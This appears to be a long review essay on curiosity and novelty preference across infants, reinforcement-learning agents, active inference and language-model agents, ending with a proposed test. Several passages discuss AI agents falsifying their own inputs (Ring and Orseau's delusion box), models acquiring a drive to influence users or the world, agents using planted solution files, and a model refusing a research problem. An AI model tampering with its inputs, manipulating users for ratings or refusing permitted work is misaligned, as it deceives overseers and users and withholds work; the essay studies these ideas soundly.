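Never Give Up multiplies two kinds of novelty, one relative to the current episode and one relative to the agent's whole life. An agent without pretraining needed about 3.1 million steps to match its result, but that comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration that Never Give Up had already done. Exploring first saves steps only if the world model is used for several tasks.

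Learning progress won in Kim and colleagues' room but isn't among these winners. The two results are compatible because Keller and colleagues' environments contained no source built to be pure noise, which traps an agent that follows prediction error. Keller and colleagues' ranking also measures how useful the resulting models are, not how closely any agent's attention resembles an infant's.

### Which objective best matches a fly

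A month earlier, an overlapping team had directly compared the behavior that objectives produce with an animal's behavior. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 objectives and no outside reward. Every tenth of a second, the simulated fly chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. The researchers then held its head still above a rolling ball in darkness, copying an experiment on nine real flies, and recorded nine half-hour runs for each objective.

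They compared the agents with the real flies on how strongly individuals favoured left or right turns and how well internal activity 8 to 15 seconds before a turn predicted its direction. As a check, they also tried to predict the direction from movement alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
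| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") matched real flies best overall, though it does not use a curiosity reward. The agent is given a random skill number and receives more reward when a second network can identify that number from the states the agent visits. DIAYN came closest to the variety of turning habits among real flies, and its ratio of internal to behavioural predictability matched theirs, at about 1.10. But its percentages for internal and behavioural predictability were both about 15 points too high. Never Give Up was closer on each percentage, but its ratio was 0.99. Ranking DIAYN first therefore depends on giving weight to the ratio and the variety.

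Nine of the 20 objectives produced agents that never turned, or turned only one way. Others, like some untrained networks, matched the flies' average turning bias but not the differences between flies. An agent can therefore match an animal's average behaviour without having learned anything. The experiment gave the flies nothing new to look at, so it is evidence about spontaneous movement, not novelty preference.

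### Separating mechanisms that produce the same curve

A matching curve rules out some objectives but usually leaves several possible. An inverted U can come from a preference for a certain level of surprisal, from learning progress in a slow learner, from Twomey and Westermann's rule, or from gain multiplied by need. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change something that affects them differently.

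| What drives attention | Noise at the preferred level of surprisal | A rare item that starts to return in later sessions | A harder but learnable item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred level of surprisal | Stays | No change if current surprisal is the same | Stays until it becomes too predictable |
| Learning progress | Leaves | No change | Turns to it after learning easier items |
| Error × plasticity | Can stay | No change | Stays while the error is moderate |
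| Gain × need | Leaves once the odds are learned | Attends to it more | Prefers it for longer once it is familiar |

The third row follows from the formula. When a small network tries to reproduce a picture of static that has far more pixels than the network can encode, its output for most pixels will stay near one half. Each of those pixels scores 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, close to the maximum of 0.148. A simulated infant using this rule could therefore keep choosing static, even though the rule helped it learn about animals.

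Noise is probably the best manipulation to try first because, if the session is long enough, it separates learners that eventually leave the noise from learners that stay. The sequences in *The Goldilocks Effect* ended after 60 seconds, when an infant might still have been learning the odds. A test of an artificial agent should run for longer than any lag in its reward. Noise can't separate learning progress from gain multiplied by need, since both predict that the learner will leave. To separate those two, the experimenter has to vary which items return while keeping their difficulty the same.

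## Predictors that can influence what they will see

Curiosity rewards give an agent a reason to look for things it can't yet predict. An error-reducing agent instead chooses actions that keep its prediction error low. It can do this by learning, by going somewhere predictable, or by changing its surroundings to match its predictions.

Active inference, a theory most closely associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes living things as agents of this general kind. According to the theory, both perception and action minimise variational free energy:

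F = −log p(o) + D(q(x) ‖ p(x | o)).

Here o is what the agent observes, x is the hidden cause, and q(x) is the agent's belief about that cause. The first term is surprisal. The second measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the ideal ones and is never negative, so free energy is at least as large as surprisal. The agent can reduce the second term by improving its beliefs, and the first by acting to change what it observes.

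### The dark room

The dark-room problem is the objection that animals that minimise surprisal should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark debate it in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. A dark room minimises H(s), the variability of the sensations themselves, whereas active inference concerns H(s | m), the average surprisal of those sensations for an agent with the model m. An animal that expects a varied world will find darkness surprising and leave, while one that evolved in caves will stay.

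For example, suppose an agent gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among eight lit scenes. Each look at darkness then has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, even though the darkness never changes, while each look at a lit scene has a surprisal of only 3.0 bits.

The reply fails if the agent learns from what it sees. Suppose the agent counts observations as the ideal learner does, with starting counts that add up to 100. After seeing darkness twelve times, it gives darkness a probability of 11.6% and each lit scene 11.0%, so the dark room is now the less surprising place. To leave dark rooms reliably, an agent needs an expectation of light that persists however much darkness it sees.

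Thornton objects that a surprise-minimising agent's behaviour depends on its model, so "it minimises surprise" fits almost any behaviour if we can choose the model freely. Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football ground that all minimise surprise and all see a pink blob. One expects solid objects and crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. Another expects blobs and does nothing. A third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

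Friston answers that evolution, or a robot designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy in its environment. This narrows the choice of model, but then the process that selected the model largely explains why the agent explores. As Clark puts it in Friston and colleagues' debate, we still have to explain how we became creatures that find dark rooms unattractive. For an artificial agent, that process is its design and training.

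Built-in expectations also don't fully explain curiosity. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes why an agent avoids an impoverished environment from why it actively explores new states. An agent that expects light could leave the dark room for a familiar lit one and never go anywhere else.

### Optimism and the long run

Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that bodily needs don't solve the problem either. Someone lying in the dark can predict quite accurately that they will get hungrier. To explain why they leave, the theory has to include a prediction they make about themselves, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms". Sun and Firestone object that this explanation is either false, because people don't seem to make these predictions, or trivially true, because we can invent a matching self-prediction for anything anyone does.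 They compare the explanation to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that agents make optimistic predictions and act to fulfil them. For example, an animal's body might keep predicting adequate glucose during a famine, which drives the animal to look for food. Whether an agent acts on a prediction or revises it depends partly on the prediction's precision, which is the agent's confidence in it. Evolution, habit and other people each set some of these precisions. *Controlled Optimism* adds that agents expect their prediction errors to keep falling, which attracts them to rich environments.

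The last suggestion could produce real curiosity, because an agent can keep reducing its errors only where it still makes some. But the suggestion is close to a learning-progress reward expressed as an expectation. It doesn't explain why the agent explores unless we can also explain why the agent expects progress.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answer with a "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that make every bodily prediction come true. Most people would still want to leave. They also point out that whether a prediction is optimistic depends on what someone wants, so the reply brings back the desires that prediction was supposed to replace. In an unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) similarly complains that the theory has no desires, drives or reward signals to explain motivation.

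Pessimistic predictions make the difficulty clearer. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may ask friends to stop them. If people acted to make their predictions come true, this person should drink more, and the friends, who now predict it too, should help them do so. A defender of this view could say that the prediction has too little precision to drive action. Precision would then determine which predictions people act to fulfil, a role usually given to desire, and we would need a way to measure it before seeing what the person did.

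In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply differently, arguing that leaving the room increases error now but reduces it later, because the agent learns about the world. Sun and Firestone ask how much later, since the account could fit nearly any result if its time horizon is flexible.

If a dark room never produces any prediction error, an agent can't reduce its total error by leaving, however far ahead it plans. Leaving helps only if the room won't stay predictable or the agent can't stay in it. Suppose that learning to predict the world outside produces 20 bits of surprisal in total. If the room is about to start producing 1 bit per step, an agent with 100 steps left avoids a net 80 bits by leaving. If the room stays fully predictable, leaving adds 20 bits.

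Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested this kind of agent in environments that don't stay predictable. They gave it the reward

r = log p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of its current situation, estimated from the situations it has met so far in the episode. In a static environment, such an agent may simply do very little. In Tetris, however, new blocks keep falling and the board fills up in ever more varied ways, so agents learned to clear rows and stopped losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks instead, and their scores got worse.

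In another of Berseth and colleagues' games, enemies chased the agent through a haunted house with a safe room at the far end. The doors were in different places each time. The trained agent searched for them, accepting more surprise early on in return for much less later. It looked curious, although it was rewarded for familiarity over the long term. The agent reached the safe room only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for rarely visited states, because the low-surprise reward alone didn't make it explore enough to find this strategy. So searching can make what an agent sees more predictable, but the agent may need another reason to explore before it discovers this.

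### Expected free energy

Seth and colleagues base their argument about the long run on expected free energy, which active-inference agents minimise when they plan. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it for a plan π as

G(π) = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[D(q(x | o) ‖ q(x | π))].

The first term is low when the plan leads to observations the agent prefers. Preferences enter as probabilities, p̃(o), as if the agent expected to see what it wants. The second term is the expected information gain about the hidden state x, and it has a minus sign, so an agent that minimises G seeks information.

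Millidge and colleagues ask where that minus sign comes from. They extend ordinary free energy into the future by keeping its form and averaging over observations that the agent hasn't yet made. They call the result the free energy of the future. In their decomposition of it, information gain has a plus sign and so is penalised. Subtracting the expected information gain from the free energy of the future gives G. They conclude that the information term in G is there by construction and doesn't follow from minimising free energy into the future.

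Seth and colleagues write that the same term arises naturally from the mathematics and isn't "bolted on ad hoc". Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley also co-wrote that reply, and the two statements are hard to reconcile. Their own paper offers a way to derive an information term, by having the agent minimise the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it prefers. They call this divergence the free energy of the expected future. Minimising it has a clear rationale, but matching a preferred future is a different principle from avoiding surprise.

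To show how much these choices matter, the table gives each formula's score for the next toss of three of the coins used earlier to compare curiosity rewards. As before, the agent has not yet learned which way the stuck coin lands. Scores are in bits, and the agent chooses the coin with the lowest score.

| Objective | What the agent prefers to see | Two-headed coin | Stuck coin | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
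| Free energy of the future | Whatever it predicts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected free energy | Whatever it predicts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Free energy of the future | Heads and tails equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected free energy | Heads and tails equally | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Free energy of the expected future | Heads and tails equally | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent avoids anything it can't predict, even a coin it could learn in one toss. Subtracting information gain removes the penalty on the stuck coin, but the agent chooses that coin only if it also likes heads and tails equally. In the last row, the agent at first has no preference between the stuck coin and the fair one. Once it has learned the stuck coin, that coin's score rises to 1 and the agent prefers the fair coin, which is the noisy-TV problem again. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the words "free energy" whether an agent will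 seek information, avoid it or settle on noise.

Later work states the extra ingredient more explicitly. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes planning as the result of placing priors over paths so that the agent expects to minimise expected free energy. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) shows that the standard formula for expected free energy requires an additional approximation. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) leaves ordinary free energy unchanged and adds "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, which make informative plans more probable from the start. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) takes the same approach.

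Nuijten and colleagues tested these priors in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of its two arms. A cue in a separate spot showed which arm held the reward. Over 200 runs, an agent with epistemic priors visited the cue and found the reward every time. Two versions without these priors never visited the cue, and they found the reward 48% and 52% of the time, which is about chance.

They conclude that the priors are necessary and sufficient for this kind of information-gathering. "Necessary" is too strong outside their comparison. The cue doubles the agent's chance of finding the reward, so a planner that worked out how it would respond to each possible cue would visit the cue even if it cared only about the reward. The versions without epistemic priors couldn't anticipate their own responses in this way. In a third task, agents with a narrow field of view had to find a key and unlock a door.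 One version without epistemic priors succeeded in 89% of runs, the same as the version with them, because the key and door came into view as it moved around. The priors do make these agents seek information, but that doesn't explain why an agent that minimises surprise would have them.

### What infants rule out

Infants are evidence against the simplest form of the theory, that learning by prediction makes a learner act to keep its current errors low. They learn by prediction, yet both *The Goldilocks Effect* and Raz et al. found that they lose interest in what they can already predict, even though attending to it would keep their errors low. A learner can therefore reduce its errors through learning without choosing its actions for that purpose.

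The evidence is weaker against active inference with built-in expectations, because a defender can say that infants expect variety and find repetition surprising. That claim is testable only if researchers fix the expectation beforehand. For example, they could show one group of infants displays that rarely change and another group displays that change often, then show both groups the same repeating picture. If infants look away because they expected variety, the first group should watch longer. The researchers would also have to check that the first group wasn't more tired or bored.

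Infant looking-time experiments don't show that learning to predict creates curiosity by itself, because none of them separates the effects of prediction from those of infants' evolved reward systems.

### Agents that can falsify their inputs

An agent that wants predictable inputs could tamper with its own senses instead of finding a dark room. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the world, which the agent can program to change its observations before they arrive. They give this box to several idealised agents based on AIXI, a theoretical design that considers every computable environment.

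"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a prediction-seeking agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input, and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that if this agent has a delusion box, which lets it replace its own inputs, it will program the box to produce a simple sequence and so stop observing the world. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ w errors before it has identified an environment with prior probability w. Suppose the agent's actual environment has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined probability of 2⁻²⁰. The agent then needs about 20 errors to discover that it has a box, but about 1,000 to understand the rest of its environment. Once it is confident about the box, it has no reason to make the remaining errors needed to understand the rest.

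The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility

u(h) = −ρ(h),

where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the environments that still fit its history h. It gains by ruling environments out. A sequence that the agent programmed itself can reveal that the box exists, but nothing about the world on the other side, so Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will not keep using the box. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proves that such an agent eventually explores optimally under certain ways of weighting the future.

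Both agents can learn and predict equally well; they differ in their objectives. But the knowledge-seeker doesn't explain where curiosity comes from, because its designers wrote the search for knowledge into its utility function. It may also be vulnerable to noise. Ring and Orseau treat every environment as a deterministic program, so any unexpected observation rules some programs out. If the agent watched a truly random coin, each toss would still rule out programs holding about half of the remaining probability, and the agent would count this as knowledge.

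Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. This gives the prediction-seeker a reason to watch for danger, because a rewritten agent might stop using the box and face the unpredictable world again. But watching for threats means accepting observations that it might fail to predict. An agent that avoids novelty could therefore still gather information about anything that might interrupt its predictable inputs. Ring and Orseau's arguments concern agents that no computer could run exactly, and they report no experiments.

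### Language models that train on their own influence

Language models affect the text that later models learn from. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that this makes them unusual active-inference agents. The models' outputs appear on web pages, feed into other software and shape people's plans and ideas. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if the results return as training data, models will become more agent-like and develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tries to give them one. They add that successive models would have to be similar enough to identify with one another.

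The counter-argument starts from how next-token training works. The training loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(next token | earlier text),

and when the text is fixed, a model can lower this loss only by predicting better. If the model's behaviour also affected which texts entered the training set, the full effect of changing θ would have two parts:

dL/dθ = E[∂ℓ/∂θ] + E[ℓ · ∂ log P_θ(text)/∂θ].

Here ℓ is the loss on a text and P_θ(text) is the probability that this text enters the training set. The first part improves predictions of whatever text arrives. The second part favours behaviour that makes easily predicted text more common. Ordinary next-token training treats the text as fixed, so it calculates only the first part, even when earlier models wrote some of the text. It therefore gives no direct incentive to influence future inputs.

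This argument is sound for a single training run, but it doesn't cover everything that happens between runs. If a model's habit shapes public text, the next model can pick up the habit by learning to imitate that text. Developers might also keep the model with the lowest loss without noticing that its predecessors had made the test data easier. Either process could favour influential behaviour without the second part of the formula, though probably much more weakly than direct training would.

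Kulveit and colleagues list three routes by which outputs could return, from the loosest loop to the tightest:

1. Model-written text reaches the web, and developers don't filter it out of the next training set.
2. Developers fine-tune later versions on users' conversations with the model.
3. The model updates continuously on its own outputs and users' responses.

By 2026, language models have written a lot of public text, and some chatbot companies train on users' conversations, so the first two routes exist in some form. The third route doesn't fit agents whose weights stay fixed while they work, such as those Amayuelas and colleagues describe.

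Reinforcement learning creates another loop, since the model trains on outputs it has just produced. Standard methods calculate something much like the second part of the formula, but with a reward in place of the prediction loss. In the human-feedback phase that Dupoux and colleagues describe, people's judgements determine that reward. A model could learn to influence its users if doing so improved its ratings, but that would be evidence of a drive for ratings rather than for predictability.

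Kulveit and colleagues derive the drive from theory and don't measure it. Measuring it would be difficult because a prediction can be self-fulfilling even when the predictor has no such drive. Suppose 51% of a town's residents prefer café A and 49% prefer café B, and a chatbot recommends A because it is more popular. If 40% of residents follow this advice and the rest split evenly, 70% will go to A. The average surprisal of a resident's choice falls from about 1 bit to 0.88 bits, although the chatbot only repeated the most common preference.

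The experimenter can detect a drive only if the most likely answer differs from the most controllable outcome. Suppose 80% of residents would follow a recommendation to go to B, perhaps because it is closer. Then 90% would end up there, and the surprisal would fall to 0.47 bits. A chatbot that predicts popularity should still recommend A, while one that acts to make the town predictable should recommend B. The experimenter could train one series of models on text that their predecessors had influenced and another on text they had not, keeping everything else the same. The results would support Kulveit and colleagues' prediction if only the first series recommended B increasingly often and B's popularity in the training text didn't explain the change.

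## Testing language-model agents for a novelty preference

Evaluators can also ask the simpler question of whether present-day language-model agents prefer the new or the familiar when given a choice. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 instead measured agents' skill at exploring when a task rewards it. Testing for an inclination to explore would mean checking whether agents still explore when doing so gains them nothing or leaves them worse off.

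### Choice tasks with uncertain payoffs

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game with four buttons that light up red or green. One button gives red 90% of the time, and the other three give red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and then guesses which button is biased. Only the guess counts, so a press is useful only for the information it gives.

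Forty-six people played 100 games each, and the researchers tested 36 combinations of model and setting on at least 1,400 games each. People found the biased button in about 61% of games, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. A perfect player would find it in 67.8%. Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did. But every model gathered worse evidence than people, and the difference was significant in all but one case. Longer reasoning reduced losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor evidence by only 3.0.

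Seeking novelty is not the best strategy in this game. After one red light from button A, there is a 37.5% chance that A is the biased button and a 20.8% chance for each of the others, so the player should press A again. After one green light, the chance that A is biased falls to about 6%, so the player should try another button. The number of new buttons an agent tries is therefore a poor measure of how well it explores.

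Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, tested older models on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. In 500 attempts, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, found 177 elements on average. GPT-4o found 35, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and Llama 3.1 8B found 9. Human players found 42 on average, but they averaged only about 159 attempts and 90% of them stopped before 500, so that figure understates their skill.

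Pan and colleagues also estimated what made each player pick one element over another. They scored an element's novelty by how rarely the player had used it, and its "empowerment" by how many new elements it was likely to lead to. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. Most of the models gave empowerment almost no weight. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made them favour rarely used elements more strongly but did not significantly change the weight on empowerment. An evaluator could therefore strengthen a model's novelty preference by raising the temperature, without changing anything the model had learned.

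Language models can still be useful for exploration. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that the models helped search large sets of meaningful options by suggesting good candidates, although a simple linear regression made better use of the results so far.

### Open environments

In tasks with buttons or elements, the agent is given a list of allowed moves. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, instead studied what agents do when they find something unexpected. They planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks, either as a file called "solution.sh" or as a documented command, and checked whether the agent saw the solution and whether it then opened or used it. The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning.

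| Tasks | Agent saw the solution | Agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (email, notes, calendars) | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often when it reasoned more, in 37% of runs at high effort compared with 11% at low effort. Prompts that told the agent to investigate every file it found also helped. With a file-editing tool, agents completed more tasks but less often used a solution they had seen, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

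To check whether the agents suspected a trap or thought that using the solution would be cheating, Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning in runs where the agent saw the solution but didn't use it. The model found no case of an agent avoiding the solution out of suspicion. Agents usually didn't mention the solution in their reasoning at all, yet they readily used the same information when it appeared in the user's prompt.

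Engländer and colleagues say the agents lack "environmental curiosity". But an agent that never noticed the file did not reject it for something familiar, just as infants who had not learned a syllable pattern could not prefer a new one. An agent that did open the file might have wanted only to finish its task. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a failure to notice useful surprises, but little evidence about whether agents like new things.

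### Runs with no assigned task

An agent's inclinations should show more clearly when it has no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, with no assignment. The agents could only store notes and message a human operator. In seven runs they built projects, such as a new search algorithm inspired by ants. In four they ran experiments on their own behaviour, and in the other seven they developed philosophical ideas about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 built projects in every run and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in every run, while Grok 4 did something different each time.

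This investigation may not have been spontaneous, because the system prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. One o3 agent then set itself the aim to "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", repeating the prompt's phrase. In a Gemini run, the agent asked about its purpose, and the operator told it that it was there for unguided exploration. Szeider also ran every model at a temperature between 0 and 0.2, so three similar runs of one model are weaker evidence of a stable tendency than they seem. Running the agents with a prompt that omits the word "explore", and with another that describes the agent as designed for rest, would show how much of the behaviour came from the instructions.

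### Base models and later training

None of these studies compares a base model, which is trained only to predict text, with the same model after reinforcement learning, so they cannot show which stage of training produced a tendency to explore. Engländer and colleagues regard base models as unable to operate as agents, which would rule out testing them with planted solutions. Guiomar and colleagues label one group of models "Base", but they use the label for models that had to answer with a single token.

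The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning on successful runs, a form of imitation. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of command-line tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with planted solutions. The AppWorld copy completed 44.2% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for the other copy. But it used the planted solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%, and it completed fewer tasks when each copy had ten attempts per task. Narrow training apparently made the agent more reliable but its behavior less varied.

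The evidence on reinforcement learning is only a loose comparison between o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, and o1 explored far better than GPT-4o in *Little Alchemy 2*. But o1 also reasoned much more before each move, and the two models may differ in other ways.

### Skill at choosing experiments

Research is a harder test of exploration, and the newest models do some of it very well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

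Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40. The model refused one of the eight problems, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changed the result.

An experiment can be good without being original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions from 18 models, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either. Most of the stronger work combined known methods.

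The best human attempts also began by measuring how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. If novelty were scored by a simple count of new experiments, Fable 5.1 would look more curious than an expert who repeated runs, even though the expert learned from the repeats how far to trust the results.

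The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. That resembles a familiarity preference, but a model might also stop at its first attempt because it can't identify what is wrong with it, or because the instructions didn't require more.

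Lack of skill is probably part of the explanation, because models also struggle when they are asked only to produce something original. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique that matched the gains of one recently published by human researchers. The models' best attempts reached 15% of those gains.

None of these results measures a drive. Opus 5.5 had a score to maximise, and choosing informative experiments was the way to do it. A model could do well on TasteVal with no interest in finding things out, or do badly despite a strong interest because it investigated the wrong things.

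### Why varied output is not investigation

Some developers try to make agents explore by making their output more varied. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas and colleagues argue that this is not investigation. Raising the temperature, searching through many lines of reasoning, and generating many answers to keep the best all change only how outputs are drawn from the same fixed model. For example, a model can produce twenty explanations of why a program crashes without identifying a test that would distinguish between them.

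They apply the same criticism to training methods that reward a model for producing text that it finds improbable, and call the reward a curiosity bonus. That bonus depends on the model's own words, so it would be the same whatever the environment did in response. Amayuelas and colleagues want to reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that meet these requirements:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
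2. Those predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context window in which it arose.
5. In open-ended work, the agent also decides what to investigate.

An agent needs only the first four to be curious about a problem that someone else has set. Amayuelas and colleagues think a few existing systems come close. WorldLLM, for instance, lists hypotheses in plain language, revises them as results arrive, and seeks out events that the hypotheses predict badly.

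Each requirement suggests a test, and other studies already supply some of the results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The best predictions closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that random variation makes unavoidable, which is evidence for the first requirement. In the button game, the models that reasoned at length guessed correctly about 40 percentage points more often after 15 presses than after two. They could not have known from training which button was biased, so they must have learned it from the presses, which meets the second requirement.

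The third is harder to establish. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 increasingly pressed the button that its evidence favoured. By the end of a long game, the button it pressed had on average a 61% chance of being the biased one, compared with about 25% without extended reasoning. These presses were far from random, which counts against the paper's general claim that current agents explore "stochastically". But GPT-5 needed the information for its final guess, so its choices don't show that it valued better predictions for any other reason. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that when the relevant computation might happen inside a model, we can conclude only that curiosity hasn't been demonstrated, not that it is absent.

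The fourth requirement seems too strict a condition for curiosity. A person with severe amnesia could be curious about a visitor and remember nothing an hour later. The requirement does matter for someone who wants an agent to build up knowledge over months.

### A proposed test

The studies so far have not compared something the learner has already met with something new, as infant researchers have done for decades. The test proposed here would make that comparison, but it has no results yet. It uses small sources of information, each of which prints a row of symbols when the agent opens it. Some sources follow a hidden rule that the agent can learn from several rows, one is already solved because it always prints the same row, and one prints random symbols.

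1. Open one source for the agent between 0 and 9 times, the range that Raz and colleagues used with infants. Add neutral text to the shorter exposures so that every agent has an equally long context.
2. Copy the run and ask only the copy to predict the next row. This measures what the agent has learned without letting the question influence its choice, which is impossible with an infant.
3. Let the original agent open the familiar source, open a new one that it knows to follow some learnable rule, or finish. Make clear that no choice earns a reward.
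4. Record the first choice, the number of further openings and the amount of reasoning the agent devotes to each source.
5. Repeat the test with a price. If the familiar source takes one command to open and the new one takes two, four or eight, the point at which the agent stops paying shows how strong the preference is.
6. Vary which source is familiar, which one comes first in the list, what the sources are called and how the instructions describe the choice.

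With zero exposures both sources are new, so the agent should choose each half the time. If it chooses one more often, it is biased towards that source's name or position.

Nine looks at the noise source are not enough to learn that it is random. An ideal learner that starts with no idea of a coin's bias still expects the tenth toss to give it about 0.06 bits of information about that bias. The description of the noise source should therefore state the odds, so that the agent has nothing left to learn about it. To compare noise with the solved source, the evaluator shows the agent both equally often and then offers only those two sources and the option to finish.

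| What drives the choice | Partly learned source or new one | Solved source or new one | Noise or solved source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Even | Even | Even |
| Novelty of the source | New | New | Even, or finishes |
| Surprisal | New | New | Noise |
| Expected information gain | Usually new | New | Finishes |
| Recent learning progress | Familiar, while its errors fall | Leaves the solved source | Finishes |
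| Gain × need | Familiar, if it is hard and likely to return | New | Finishes |
| Low current error | Familiar | Solved | Solved |
| The instructions | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

The middle comparison is the closest to an ordinary habituation experiment, but it separates the hypotheses least, because five different drives would lead an agent to leave a source it has already solved. Noise separates them better, because an agent that keeps giving something up to open a noise source, even after learning the odds, is seeking surprise rather than knowledge.

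A simplified version would work with base models. The evaluator writes the episode as a transcript that ends just before the name of the source the agent opens next, then records the probability the model gives each name. Developers of open models could run this test on the same model after pretraining, after imitation training and after reinforcement learning. If the preference appeared only after reinforcement learning, prediction alone would be an unlikely cause.

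### How many choices are enough

Suppose an agent picks the new source in 60% of 200 independent pairs. If it had no preference, the standard error would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The result is 10 points above chance, which is 2.8 standard errors. An agent with no preference would stray that far from 50% in either direction about once in 200 such experiments. The 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%, so the preference is probably real but could be slight. To detect a true rate of 55% four times out of five, the evaluator would need about 780 pairs.

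Independence is the difficult part. If the evaluator takes m choices from each run, and choices within a run have a correlation of ρ, then n choices are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

If each of ten runs contains 20 choices, and choices within a run have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 choices provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. The same 60% is then only 1.3 standard errors above chance. At a temperature of zero, repeating one prompt 200 times may provide little more information than running it once, so the evaluator should generate new sources, names and rules for every pair.

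Testing each exposure level separately also raises the risk of a false positive. With nine levels above zero and the usual 5% threshold, an agent with no preference has about a 37% chance of showing a "significant" one at one or more levels. It is better to decide in advance to fit one curve across all the levels. That curve would also show whether an early familiarity preference gives way to a later novelty preference, as Hunter and Ames proposed for infants.

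### What spoils the test

Instructions can create the preference that a test is meant to measure, as they may have done in Szeider's runs. Even neutral instructions may lead the agent to infer that the evaluator added a new source for it to open. Averaging across wordings can hide this effect. An agent that chooses the new source 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under another averages 60%, but has no stable preference. Evaluators should therefore report each wording separately. They should also keep the agent's tools the same, since adding one tool changed how often Engländer and colleagues' agents looked into what they found.

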